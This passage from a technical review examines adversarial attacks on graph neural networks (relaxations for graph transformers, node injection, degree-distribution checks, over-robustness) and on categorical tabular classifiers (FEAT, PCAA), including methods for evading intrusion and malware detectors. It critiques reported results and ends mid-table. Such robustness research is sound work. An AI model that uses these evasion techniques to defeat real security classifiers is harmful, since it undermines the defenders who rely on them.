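Against an ordinary GCN, the baseline is far behind the other attacks, so the gradients clearly help there. Against GNNGuard, it nearly matches them on Cora. On Citeseer, it equals Nettack and leads PGD and PR-BCD by 12 successes in 750 attacks, which is well within the variation between runs.

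Gradients may still be useful against GNNGuard. The attacks in the table chose their edits against a fixed surrogate, and GNNGuard is one of the defences for which adaptive attacks made the most difference in the earlier study. Ngo and colleagues ran an adaptive version of PR-BCD and found only marginal differences, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the earlier study designed a separate attack for each defence and tested much larger budgets. L1D-RND is still a useful check, because if an attack can't beat it, the attacker's gradient probably contains little information about that victim.

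With a budget of one edit, an attack never has to combine flips, so these figures also can't show errors in combining them, which is where EvA gained most over PR-BCD. They mainly measure how well each attack ranks single edits and how closely its surrogate resembles the victim model.

Even so, some earlier rankings don't hold up. When Ngo and colleagues retrained the GCN after the edit, Nettack, a 2018 attack, had the highest success rate on both Cora and Citeseer, leading PR-BCD by less than one point on Cora and about two on Citeseer. Results varied by four to seven points between runs, so the benchmark doesn't establish that Nettack is better, but it doesn't support the claim that newer attacks outperform it either.

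Other attacks have also done worse in comparisons run by someone else. Zhu and colleagues reported that the partial graph attack outperformed earlier global attacks, but in the EvA tests on Cora-ML it left a GCN with 70.9% accuracy, compared with 66.5% under PR-BCD at the same 5% budget.

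## Why a relaxation has to be rebuilt for each graph model and domain

Most of the attacks described so far target a GCN or a similar model, where relaxing the edges takes almost no work because the formula accepts fractional edge weights and degrees. Other models contain steps that make sense only for whole edges, so an attacker has to replace those steps before following a gradient. The attacker also has to know which edits are possible, which depends on what the nodes and edges represent.

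### A relaxed copy of a graph transformer

A graph transformer is a GNN that uses attention, the mechanism behind large language models. Each node takes a weighted average over all the nodes in the graph, including those it has no edge to. If $w_{ij}$ is a learned score for how relevant node $j$ is to node $i$, the weight is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}}}.$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ doesn't appear in this formula, so the model needs another source of information about the edges. This is usually a position encoding, a set of numbers computed from $A$ that describes where a node is in the graph.

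Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, built attacks on five such models. For each one, they made a relaxed copy that accepts fractional edges, searched for edits on the copy with PR-BCD, and tested the rounded edits on the real model. They wanted each copy to have three properties:

1. It gives the same output as the real model on every graph with whole edges.
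2. Its output changes continuously with the edge weights and has a gradient almost everywhere.
3. It doesn't take much more time or memory than the real model.

The second property allows kinks but not jumps. Neural networks already contain functions with a kink at zero, and gradient methods cope with them.

| Model | How it uses the graph | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | Node degrees and shortest-path distances | Interpolates between whole degrees and distances |
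| GRIT | Random-walk probabilities and node degrees | Nothing beyond the edge weights |
| SAN | Eigenvectors, and separate attention for linked and unlinked pairs | Approximates the eigenvectors and blends the two kinds of attention |
| GPS | Eigenvectors, and averaging over neighbours | Approximates the eigenvectors and scales each neighbour's contribution |
| Polynormer | Attention among neighbours, with no position encoding | Scales the attention by the edge weight |

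### Shortest paths and random walks

Graphormer learns a vector $z_d$ for each degree $d$ and a number $b_s$ for each distance $s$. It adds $z_d$ to the attributes of nodes with degree $d$, and $b_s$ to the attention score of two nodes that are $s$ steps apart. It stores these vectors and numbers in lookup tables, which have no entries for fractional values such as a degree of 3.4 or a distance of 2.5. Foth and colleagues interpolate between the nearest entries, so a node with degree 3.4 gets $0.6z_3+0.4z_4$.

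They also need a way to measure distance along fractional edges. A weak new edge shouldn't make two distant nodes adjacent, so they give an edge of weight $a$ the length $1/a$ and take the shortest path. A whole edge has length 1, and an absent edge is infinitely long. Suppose two nodes are three steps apart and the attacker inserts a direct edge of weight 0.4 between them. Its length is 2.5, which is shorter than the existing path, so the relaxed copy uses the average of $b_2$ and $b_3$.

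With this choice, the distance has zero gradient while the new edge's weight is below $1/3$, because the old route is still shorter. PR-BCD starts new flips near zero, so at first the distances don't help the attacker decide whether to insert this edge. The degrees still provide a gradient, which may raise the weight above $1/3$, after which the distances also contribute.

GRIT is much easier to relax because its position encoding is also defined for fractional edge weights. The encoding uses the matrix $M=D^{-1}A$, where $D$ holds the node degrees. Each entry of $M$ is the probability that a random walker at one node steps to another, and the powers of $M$ give the probabilities after several steps. If a node has three neighbours with edge weights 1, 1 and 0.5, the walker moves to them with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. GRIT also uses $\log(1+d)$ for a node of degree $d$, which is defined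 for fractional degrees too.

### Eigenvectors that jump

SAN and GPS describe a node's position with eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian, $L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$. They use only the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which capture the graph's broad structure. $L$ changes smoothly with the edge weights, but its eigenvectors may not.

One difficulty is that eigenvectors are not unique. Their signs are arbitrary, and when two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors can point in many directions. For example, every nonzero vector is an eigenvector of the $2\times2$ identity matrix, but if an attacker adds a tiny amount to one diagonal entry, only vectors along the coordinate axes still are. If a program had chosen $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ as its eigenvectors, they would turn by 45 degrees. The problem is milder when eigenvalues are close but not equal, but it still makes the gradients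 numerically unstable.

Foth and colleagues avoid differentiating the eigenvectors directly. If $u_i$ is the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ and the attacker changes the Laplacian by $\delta L$, standard perturbation theory gives

$$\delta\lambda_i\approx u_i^\top\delta L\,u_i,\qquad \delta u_i\approx\sum_{j:\,\lambda_j\neq\lambda_i}\frac{u_j^\top\delta L\,u_i}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\,u_j.$$

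The relaxed copy replaces the true values with these estimates, which are simple functions of the edge weights and have well-defined gradients. The instability comes from the denominator, since a gap of 0.01 between two eigenvalues multiplies the change by 100. For repeated eigenvalues, the program first picks the eigenvectors that fit the attacker's change, which would be the coordinate axes in the example above.

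Strictly speaking, this copy doesn't have the first of the three properties. The estimates are exact on the original graph, where $\delta L=0$, but a set of whole flips can change $L$ substantially, and the copy will then generally disagree with the real model. On one dataset, edits chosen against an ordinary GCN damaged SAN more than edits chosen with SAN's own relaxed copy, and Foth and colleagues suggest that approximation errors could be responsible.

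Foth and colleagues also tried moving repeated eigenvalues at least 0.0001 apart and differentiating through the exact calculation. In their ablations on three other datasets, this worked about as well as the approximation. So the approximation was probably not a major weakness on those three, though the ablations don't cover the dataset where the attack on SAN did poorly.

### Half an edge and half a node

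SAN has another step that requires whole edges. It learns separate attention weights for linked and unlinked pairs, and a pair joined by half an edge belongs to neither group. In the relaxed copy, every pair takes part in both calculations, with weights

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij}=\frac{p_{ij}\,e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\,e^{w_{ik}}}.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the edge's weight in the calculation for linked pairs and one minus that weight in the calculation for unlinked pairs. When each edge is either fully present or absent, every $p_{ij}$ is 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to the original. The same formula relaxes the attention among neighbours in Polynormer.

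Attacks that insert new nodes need a further adjustment. In a GCN, a new node joined to the graph by an edge of weight 0.001 has almost no effect. In a graph transformer, all the other nodes attend to the new node as soon as it is present, however weak its edge is. Foth and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that node $i$ is connected to the graph:

$$p_i=1-\prod_{j}(1-A'_{ij}\,p_j).$$

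The product is taken over the node's neighbours. These may also be new nodes, so the program applies the formula a few times. A new node with edges of weight 0.5 to two of the graph's original nodes gets a probability of $1-0.5^2=0.75$. The relaxed copy then scales the attention the node receives by this probability.

### What the rebuilt attacks achieved

Foth and colleagues tested the attacks on four datasets. CLUSTER contains synthetic graphs with about 117 nodes in six clusters. One node in each cluster is labeled, and the model predicts the cluster of every other node. Reddit Threads contains small graphs of users who replied to one another, and the model predicts whether the thread is a discussion. In the two fake-news datasets, politifact and gossipcop, each graph is a tree of retweets of one news story. Each test used 50 graphs and four random seeds.

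The table gives accuracy on CLUSTER with a budget of 1% of the edges, or about 20 flips per graph. It shows the strongest combination of relaxations where Foth and colleagues tried several. In the last two columns, the attacker could not change any edges of the labelled nodes.

| | No attack | Random edits | Gradient attack | Random edits, labelled nodes protected | Gradient attack, labelled nodes protected |
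|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8% | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| GRIT | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% | 72.3% | 65.3% |
| SAN | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9% | 68.9% | 62.9% |

The gradient attacks were much stronger than random edits, so the relaxed copies provided useful gradients. But the task is also fragile, because each cluster has only one labelled node and most of the attacks' edits involved those nodes. When Foth and colleagues protected them, the gradient attack's lead over random edits shrank from about 20 points to 10 for Graphormer and from 25 points to 7 for GRIT.

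Foth and colleagues tested Graphormer's degree and distance relaxations separately and together, and found that using more relaxations didn't always make the attack stronger. The version that did the most damage on CLUSTER did the least damage when the labelled nodes were protected, leaving accuracy at 68.5%. No version was consistently best, so they advise trying the relaxations one at a time.

On the fake-news datasets, the attacker could only add accounts to a retweet tree, and the result had to remain a tree. The new accounts came from other trees in the dataset, so their attributes belonged to real users. Changing 2% of the edges halved some models' accuracy. An average tree has 57 edges on gossipcop and 130 on politifact, so a 2% change adds about one account on gossipcop and three on politifact.

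With a 10% budget, Graphormer's accuracy fell from 98% to 38% on gossipcop and from 92% to 66.5% on politifact. GRIT's fell from 98% to 34.5% on one of the two datasets. (The paper lists this result under politifact, but the accuracies without an attack suggest that GRIT's columns are swapped.) SAN lost much less accuracy. On gossipcop, the gradient attack left it with 89.5% accuracy and the random baseline left it with 87.5%. The experiment can't show whether SAN resists these edits or its relaxed copy gives poor gradients.

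An attacker doesn't always have to rebuild the relaxation. On gossipcop, edits designed for other graph transformers were sometimes the strongest of all, though that result takes the best of up to eight attacks. Foth and colleagues recommend trying such transferred edits as a quick check before designing an attack for a new architecture. Random search, which uses no gradients, never worked well on Reddit Threads, even with as many model evaluations as the gradient attack.

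### Rules that keep the edited graph plausible

Even a perfect gradient may point to an edit that the attacker can't make or that a defender would notice. A budget on the number of flips doesn't prevent this, so several attacks add other rules.

Nettack's main rule for edges protects the degree distribution. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree $d$ is roughly proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, which is called a power law. Zügner and colleagues estimate the exponent from the $n$ nodes whose degree is at least some minimum $d_{\min}$:

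$$\alpha\approx1+n\left[\sum_i\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\right]^{-1}.$$

They then ask whether the clean and attacked graphs could share one power law. Let $\ell$ be the log-likelihood of a set of degrees under the power law fitted to that set. The test statistic is

$$\Lambda=2\big[\ell(\text{clean})+\ell(\text{attacked})-\ell(\text{both combined})\big].$$

$\Lambda$ is close to zero if a single power law fits both sets of degrees as well as two separate ones do. Nettack permits a flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. Small attacks can meet this threshold because they leave most degrees unchanged. Five new edges at one target in Cora-ML change the degrees of only six of its 2,810 nodes, so the two sets of degrees are almost identical. By contrast, two independent samples from the same power law would exceed the threshold 95% of the time.

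The test suits a greedy attack. Each flip changes only two node degrees, so the program can update $\Lambda$ in constant time and remove forbidden flips from the candidates. The test is harder to combine with PGD, whose projection enforces only a limit on the sum of the flips. Whether one flip passes the test depends on all the others, so the attacker would need a new projection or would have to check the test during rounding.

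Metattack's ban on isolating nodes raises a similar difficulty. A greedy attack can comply by never removing a node's last edge, though it can replace that edge if it adds the new one first. A relaxed attack might give each of a node's two edges a 50% chance of deletion, which leaves the node with a total edge weight of 1. The node is still connected in the fractional graph, but sampling the deletions independently isolates it a quarter of the time.

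Per-node budgets, which cap the changes at each node, are easier to relax because each is a limit on a sum. But PGD's simple projection, which subtracts the same amount from every flip, doesn't work here because each edge counts towards the budgets of two nodes. Foth and colleagues note that *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* extended PR-BCD to handle such limits.

### When a permitted edit changes the right answer

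An adversarial example is supposed to change the model's prediction but not the correct answer. People can check this by looking at an image, but not by looking at a large graph. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual rules permit many edits that do change the correct answer.

Checking the degree distribution offers little protection. Replacing two edges, a–b and c–d, with a–d and c–b leaves every node's degree the same, so $\Lambda$ doesn't change. An attacker could rewire the entire graph by repeating such swaps and still pass Nettack's test.

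To measure how often the correct answer changes, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from a known random process. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes have an edge with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives roughly the same mix of neighbours as in Cora. The attributes come from two overlapping bell curves whose centres are $K$ standard deviations apart. Because the process is known, they can calculate each node's most likely class before and after an attack, and they treat that class as the correct answer.

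A few added edges can change which class is more likely for a node. An edge to a node in a given class is $0.63/0.15=4.2$ times as likely if the first node also belongs to that class, so each neighbour adds $\ln 4.2\approx1.44$ to the log-odds of its own class. Suppose a node has three neighbours from its own class and one from the other. Its edges favour its own class by $2\ln 4.2\approx2.87$, and with $K=1$, typical attributes add another 0.5. Three new edges to the other class subtract 4.31, making the other class more likely.

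Gosch and colleagues connected each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the most likely class changed. The first row gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses only the attributes.

| | $K=0.1$ | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from attributes alone | 50.8% | 68.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Answer changes after 1 new edge | 14.3% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
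| After 3 new edges | 58.5% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| After as many as the node's degree | 75.7% | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| After two more than its degree | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Nettack's original tests used a budget of the target node's degree plus two. With $K=1$, changing that many edges changed the correct class for 99.4% of nodes. This rarely happens when the attributes alone identify the class, but in that case the model hardly needs a graph.

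If an edit changes a node's correct label but not the model's prediction, the model is wrong, yet the usual measure of robustness counts this as a success. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. With a budget equal to each node's degree and $K=0.5$, it accounted for 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack. Under strong attacks, the models ranked in the same order with or without correcting for over-robustness, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

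The most likely class is arguably not always the correct answer. A fraudster who fakes links to honest customers is still a fraudster, even if the links make him look honest, and a false citation doesn't change what a paper is about. The attack does real harm in both cases. But on the synthetic graphs, even the best possible classifier would make the same mistake, because the graph no longer contains enough evidence to avoid it. A successful attack with a large per-node budget is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in a particular GNN.

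The two-class graphs are also much simpler than a real citation network, where nobody knows the process that created the edges. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues could only show that a GCN often keeps its prediction after many edits. Under the weak attack, the prediction stayed the same after more than ten edits for half of the nodes with a single neighbour. This looks like over-robustness, but they could not confirm it without a reference classifier.

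### Citations and chemical bonds

In a citation network, almost any edge is possible, because an author can cite an unrelated paper even if the citation may look odd. In a molecule, where the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds, adding or removing an edge usually doesn't produce a substance that could exist.

A carbon atom normally forms four bonds and a hydrogen atom one. Ethane has two carbon atoms joined by a single bond, each bonded to three hydrogen atoms. Adding an edge from a hydrogen atom to the other carbon would give the hydrogen two bonds and the carbon five. Removing the edge between the carbons would split the molecule in two. An attacker could remove a hydrogen atom from each carbon and make the single bond a double one, but the result is ethene, which has different properties.

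In a molecular graph, each atom can form only a limited number of bonds. An attacker could include this limit in a relaxation as a bound on a sum, much like a per-node budget, but the molecule must still obey it after rounding. The molecule must also be connected and stable, which limits of this kind don't ensure. Even a valid edit usually produces a new molecule whose properties would have to be measured or calculated again, so a change in the model's prediction may be correct.

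Graph transformers are most widely used on molecules, but Foth and colleagues left molecules out of their tests because they think attacks matter little in practice there. A chemist who submits a molecule to a model usually wants the right answer and has little reason to mislead it. Attacks on molecular models can still reveal errors, but only if the edits produce real molecules and someone knows the correct answers for them.

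### Does an attack without gradients avoid the problem?

An attacker might avoid having to rebuild the relaxation by using an attack that doesn't need gradients. *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) presents one such attack, called PEA, which adds new nodes to the graph at test time. It requires no gradient, surrogate model or repeated search. The attacker queries the victim model only once, to get its final representation of each node.

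The method comes from a linearised GCN like Nettack's surrogate, written here as $Z=S^2X\Theta$, with $S$ for the normalised adjacency matrix and $\Theta$ for the weights. Suppose the new nodes have all-zero attributes, and let $S_v$ be the matrix of edge weights between the original and new nodes. Information can now travel from an original node to a new one and back, which changes the original nodes' representations by exactly

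$$S_vS_v^\top X\Theta.$$

Kohli and Sikdar limit the sum of the squared entries of $S_v$ to $\Delta^2$ and look for the largest possible change. The solution is $S_v=\Delta\,u_1v^\top$, where $u_1$ is the leading eigenvector of $HH^\top$, $H=X\Theta$, and $v$ is any unit vector. The new edges therefore follow the strongest pattern in the nodes' representations.

The attacker doesn't know $H$, so he uses the observed output $Z$ instead. The evidence for this substitution is experimental. Kohli and Sikdar also justify it with an inequality, but in the last step they equate the attack's damage with an upper limit on it that depends only on the budget, so the inequality can't show that one choice of edges is better than another.

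The linear GCN had 86.9% accuracy on Cora without an attack, and the table shows how many percentage points the attack removed. ATDGIA is the strongest of the four earlier injection attacks at these budgets.

| New nodes | 27 | 135 | 270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEA | 0.7 | 41.6 | 58.7 |
| Random edge weights | 0.9 | 33.3 | 56.4 |
| ATDGIA | 2.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 |

PEA did the most damage when many nodes were added, but random edge weights came close and also beat ATDGIA, so most of PEA's strength can't come from the eigenvector. It more likely comes from the kind of edge the attacker may add. PEA doesn't round its solution, so the victim receives a graph with fractional edges. The budget also favors weak edges because it adds up squared weights. An edge of weight 0.1 uses only 0.01 of the budget, so 100 of them use as much as one whole edge, compared with ten under PGD's budget.

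PEA uses no gradients but still relaxes edges to fractional values. In the attacks on graph transformers, fractional edges exist only in the attacker's copy of the model, but PEA needs a victim model that accepts them, so a check for whole edges would block this version of the attack. Kohli and Sikdar say that filtering the input would prevent much of the damage. They also describe a version with whole edges, which keeps only the largest entries for each new node.

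The attack also depends on how the victim model represents the graph. Some GNNs, such as GraphSAGE, normally use a list of neighbours, without edge weights. They are vulnerable only if the software multiplies by the adjacency matrix to save time. If the software expects an already normalised matrix and the attacker can edit it directly, adding two nodes is enough to lower accuracy on Cora by 59 points. A standard Graphormer looks up whole-number distances, so its output is undefined for PEA's fractional edges.

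The domain matters just as much. Kohli and Sikdar also tested PEA on molecular datasets and report that small changes can noticeably worsen predictions. But a node with no attributes and a bond of strength 0.1 doesn't represent any atom, so these tests reveal a weakness in the software's input checks and don't show that the model misjudges real molecules. In traffic forecasting, a model may expect weighted edges, so a check that allows only whole edges would reject valid data.

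An evolutionary search such as EvA needs no relaxed copy of the model, because it adds or removes whole edges and evaluates the real model on the result. The attacker must still decide which edits the search may propose, and for a molecule that requires knowledge of chemistry.

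## Attacks on categorical tabular data

Many classifiers work on tables whose columns hold categories, such as a card type, a diagnosis code or the kind of event in a system log. These values have no natural order, so an attacker has to replace one with another rather than change it slightly, as with a price. Choosing the replacements is a combinatorial search like the one for edges, except that each column may have hundreds of alternatives and a change affects only its own row.

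### Changing a few columns

Take a row $x$ with $N$ columns and correct class $y$. The attacker may alter at most $\Delta$ columns, and each new value has to come from a list of permitted categories. Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, write this as

$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal S(x)}\ \mathcal L(f(x'),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_0\le\Delta.$$

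The set $\mathcal S(x)$ contains every row that the attacker may produce, and $\|x'-x\|_0$ is the number of columns in which $x'$ and $x$ differ. The classifier $f$ is already trained, so this is an evasion attack.

The standard hard case is a set of intrusion reports from a security vendor. Each report is a sequence of 20 logged events, each event is one of 1,103 types, and the classifier predicts how urgent the threat is. There are about 22,000 ways to change one event and about $2.5\times10^{19}$ ways to change five.

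Programmers usually use one-hot encoding to feed a category to a neural network. If a payment can be by card, transfer or cash, a card payment becomes $(1,0,0)$ and a transfer becomes $(0,1,0)$. Replacing one with the other changes two entries of the vector but counts as one edit. The network often multiplies this vector by a learned matrix, which gives each category its own embedding.

A relaxation lets the entries of a column's one-hot vector take fractional values that add up to 1, such as $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$. The network then receives a blend of embeddings that matches no real payment. A column needs one number between 0 and 1 for each category, while an edge flip needs only one in total.

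The loss has a gradient with respect to the blend. If its derivatives for card, transfer and cash are $(0.2,0.5,-0.1)$ and the payment is currently by card, switching to a transfer should raise the loss by about $0.5-0.2=0.3$, and switching to cash should lower it by about 0.3. As with edges, this estimate uses the slope at the start of the change, so it can be wrong for a full replacement.

### Greedy search and its cost

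The obvious method without gradients is forward stepwise greedy search. In each round, the attacker tries every permitted category in every unchanged column and keeps the change that helps the attack most. Five rounds on the intrusion data take about 99,000 evaluations of the classifier.

Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, describe a more thorough version. It combines each new candidate with every subset of the columns already changed, so a later round can drop an earlier change that has become useless. After $t$ changes there are $2^t$ subsets. With $M$ categories per column, $T$ rounds take about

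$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(N-t)\,M\,2^t$$

evaluations, or 576,000 for five rounds on the intrusion data. In practice the search stops as soon as the prediction changes. Bao and colleagues report an average of 37,000 evaluations there, so many attacks must have succeeded after one or two changes.

Greedy search has a strong guarantee if the attack's objective is submodular, meaning that each change adds less the more changes the attacker has already made. But Bao and colleagues point out that this property doesn't hold for classifiers in general. A greedy attacker can therefore miss changes that work only in combination, as it can with edge edits.

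### FEAT: a shortlist and a bandit

FEAT, the attack by Bao and colleagues, tries to avoid most of these evaluations. It uses gradients to decide which columns deserve attention, then treats the choice among them as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who has to divide his plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines he has hardly tried. Here each column is a machine. The attack works as follows:

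1. Relax the one-hot entries, compute the gradient of the classifier's output, and keep the $L$ columns where its magnitude is largest.
2. Change each of these columns once and record a reward, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, plus 1 to keep it from being negative.
3. For a few rounds, change the column with the highest upper confidence bound and update its record.
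4. Compute the gradient again on the altered row, draw up a new shortlist, and repeat until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

The upper confidence bound for column $l$ is

$$B_l=\bar\mu_l+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\,v_l\log t}{t_l}}+\frac{\log t}{t_l},$$

where $\bar\mu_l$ and $v_l$ are the mean and variance of its rewards so far, $t$ is the number of rounds and $t_l$ is the number of times the attacker has chosen this column. The last two terms shrink as $t_l$ grows, so they favour columns with a short record. Suppose that after ten rounds one column has an average reward of 0.6 over eight tries and another has 0.5 over two, both with a variance of 0.01. With $\alpha=2$, their bounds are 0.96 and 1.80, and the attacker tries the second column next.

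Bao and colleagues tested FEAT on four datasets: the intrusion reports, Windows programs described by 5,000 yes-or-no signatures, hospital records containing 4,130 possible diagnosis codes, and Yelp reviews in which each word is a column. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of evaluations per row. "Gradient shortlist with greedy search" is an earlier method called OMPGS. The random version of FEAT picks its shortlist without a gradient.

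| | Intrusion, 5 changes | Malware, 14 changes | Hospital, 6 changes | Yelp, 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 80% (37,000) | 88% (213,256) | 84% (58,000) | 97% (24,000) |
| Gradient shortlist with greedy search | 77% (127) | 80% (27,758) | 94% (35) | 96% (7,000) |
| FEAT, random shortlist | 74% (2,500) | 87% (9,959) | 94% (7,108) | 90% (2,057) |
| FEAT | 92% (111) | 91% (5,923) | 94% (20) | 97% (887) |

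FEAT needed the fewest evaluations on every dataset, and no other attack in the table had a higher success rate, though its lead in success rate was clear only on the intrusion data. The limit of 1,000 seconds per row may also have hurt greedy search's results, since it took an average of 435 seconds on the malware data and 482 on the hospital records.

The evaluation counts should be read with some caution. Bao and colleagues' formula has FEAT try all $M$ categories of each shortlisted column, which takes at least 1,103 evaluations on the intrusion data, but the reported average is 111. The program must have skipped most of the categories, perhaps by using the gradient to choose among them, or counted evaluations differently. Some of the timings are also odd. When the budget on the intrusion data rose from five changes to six, greedy search used nearly twice as many evaluations, but its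 running time fell from 136 seconds to 56.

How much a shortlist can help depends heavily on the dataset. In the intrusion data, changing one column moved the classifier's confidence by more than 0.5 on average, while changing any other column moved it by less than 0.2. In the malware data, all 5,000 signatures had nearly the same effect, between 0.435 and 0.502, and even a random shortlist raised success almost to FEAT's level.

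### What the regret bound covers

Bao and colleagues support FEAT with a bound on its regret, the total reward that the attacker loses by not always choosing the best column. Let $\rho_l$ be the gap between the expected rewards of the best column and column $l$, and let $\delta_l^2$ be the variance of column $l$'s rewards. After $T$ rounds,

$$\mathbb E[R_T]\ \le\ \log T\,\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(16+\frac{8\,\delta_l^2}{\rho_l}\Big)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-2}\,\sum_{l=1}^{L}\rho_l.$$

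Regret therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But the result assumes that each column's rewards come from a fixed distribution, and in an attack every change can alter the effect of the next one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that rewards can drift in this way, and they have no proof that the drift is harmless. They restart the bandit every few rounds. They also observed that, over about six rounds, the rewards of the ten most sensitive columns varied by less than 1% of their average.

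The restarts create another difficulty, because a logarithmic bound is useful only over many rounds and gives no information over six. For six rounds, the term $16\log T$ alone contributes about 28.7 for each column, but the total loss can't exceed 12 because rewards lie between 0 and 2.

It also measures the wrong thing for an attacker with a budget. It compares against repeatedly choosing the best single column, but a successful attack may need a combination of columns. The sum covers only the shortlist, so it leaves out any harm done by excluding a useful column.

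A separate theorem justifies the shortlist by giving an upper limit on how much a set of changes can alter a smooth classifier's output. This limit grows with the gradient, so a large gradient allows a large effect but does not guarantee one. The experiments are better evidence for FEAT than either theorem.

### What "domain-agnostic" means

Bao and colleagues call FEAT domain-agnostic because it needs no knowledge of what the columns mean. The attacker supplies the classifier and the permitted categories, and the search is the same for malware and hospital records. Their main reason for not relying on domain knowledge comes from security, where experts would have to write new rules for every type of system and can't write any for an attack that nobody has seen.

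They criticize domain-specific attacks, mainly those on text, for relying on rules of grammar and meaning, searching by trial and error, and offering no guarantee about the quality of the result. Their experiments include two domain-specific attacks, both for text. TextFooler replaces words with others that have similar embeddings, and TextBugger introduces small misspellings. With six changes on Yelp, TextFooler succeeded on 88% of the reviews and TextBugger on 64%, compared with 97% for FEAT.

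The rules exist to keep a sentence readable, which a success rate doesn't measure, so this comparison doesn't show that they are a mistake. It also doesn't show that knowledge of other domains is unnecessary, because someone still has to decide which categories are permitted. Replacing one logged event with any of 1,102 others, for example, may produce a sequence that no computer would record. Bao and colleagues note that greedy search can take such rules as an add-on, in which case only the search itself is domain-agnostic.

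### PCAA: choosing probabilities instead of categories

The Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack (PCAA) is closer to the relaxations used on graphs. Xu, He and colleagues give each column $i$ a probability distribution $\pi_i$ over its permitted categories. The attacker adjusts all these distributions together, then draws whole rows from them. The aim is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{x'\sim\pi}\,\mathcal L(f(x'),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(\|x'-x\|_0\ge\Delta\big)\le\delta,$$

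where $\delta$ is a small probability. PGD on a graph maximises the loss at one fractional point, whereas this objective is the average loss over the rows that the attacker might actually draw. If he could compute it exactly, a blend of categories could never look more harmful than the real rows behind it.

The difficulty is that drawing a category has no useful derivative. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn category the same and occasionally replaces it with a different one. PCAA gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax. Let $g_j$ be random noise from the Gumbel distribution. Adding $g_j$ to $\log\pi_{ij}$ for each category $j$ and picking the largest total gives an exact draw from $\pi_i$. The Gumbel-softmax replaces "pick the largest" with a smooth version:

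$$x'_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_{ij}+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big((\log\pi_{ik}+g_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

Suppose a column has probabilities $(0.7,0.2,0.1)$ and the noise is $(0.1,1.2,-0.3)$. The first category has the largest sum of log-probability and noise, so an exact draw would be $(1,0,0)$. With a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the formula gives $(0.51,0.44,0.05)$, and with a temperature of 0.1 it gives $(0.82,0.18,0.00)$. Lower temperatures bring the sample closer to a real category but make the gradients more erratic.

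At each step, the attacker draws several sets of noise, averages the resulting gradients and moves the probabilities in that direction. The classifier still receives blended categories during this search, so some relaxation error remains, though less than for a blend spread widely across categories.

### A penalty that does not count edits

The limit on the number of changes has no useful gradient either. Xu, He and colleagues replace it with the cross-entropy between each column's original category and its new distribution. If $p_i$ is the probability that column $i$ changes, the cross-entropies add up to

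$$-\sum_i\log(1-p_i),$$

and the attacker pays a penalty whenever this sum exceeds a threshold $\zeta$.

The paper describes the sum as an approximation of the number of changed columns, but the expected number is $\sum_ip_i$, which can be quite different. Four columns that each change with probability 0.5 give 2 expected edits and a sum of 2.77. Twenty columns with probability 0.1 give the same expected number but a sum of only 2.11. Two columns with probability 0.99 give 1.98 expected edits and a sum of 9.21, and the sum would be infinite if either change were certain.

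For the same expected number of edits, the penalty is lower for many unlikely changes than for a few likely ones, though an attacker with a small budget usually wants the latter. The product of the terms $1-p_i$ is the probability that a draw leaves the whole row unchanged, so keeping the sum below $\zeta$ means that at least a fraction $e^{-\zeta}$ of draws are the original row. With $\zeta=2.77$, that is one draw in sixteen.

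The substituted sum is never smaller than the expected number of edits, so keeping it below $\zeta$ limits the probability of making $\Delta$ or more edits to at most $\zeta/\Delta$. In the four-column example, 31% of draws still exceed the budget of two edits.

Repeated sampling compensates for much of this. For each of several values of $\zeta$, Xu, He and colleagues draw 100 rows and count the attack as successful if any row within the budget is misclassified. Even if each draw had only a 3% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed 95% of the time. In a few columns they examined, the final distribution also put most of its weight on one category, sometimes a new one. A strict limit on the sum would prevent several columns from doing this at once, but the penalty is soft, so the attacker can exceed the threshold if doing so increases the loss enough.

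### How PCAA compares with search

The table shows success rates on the intrusion data. The search attacks first rank the columns and keep as many as the budget allows. The near-exhaustive attack then tries every combination of categories in those columns, while the greedy attack chooses a category for one column at a time.

| Changes allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exhaustive search | 66.1% | 81.2% | over 10 hours | over 10 hours |
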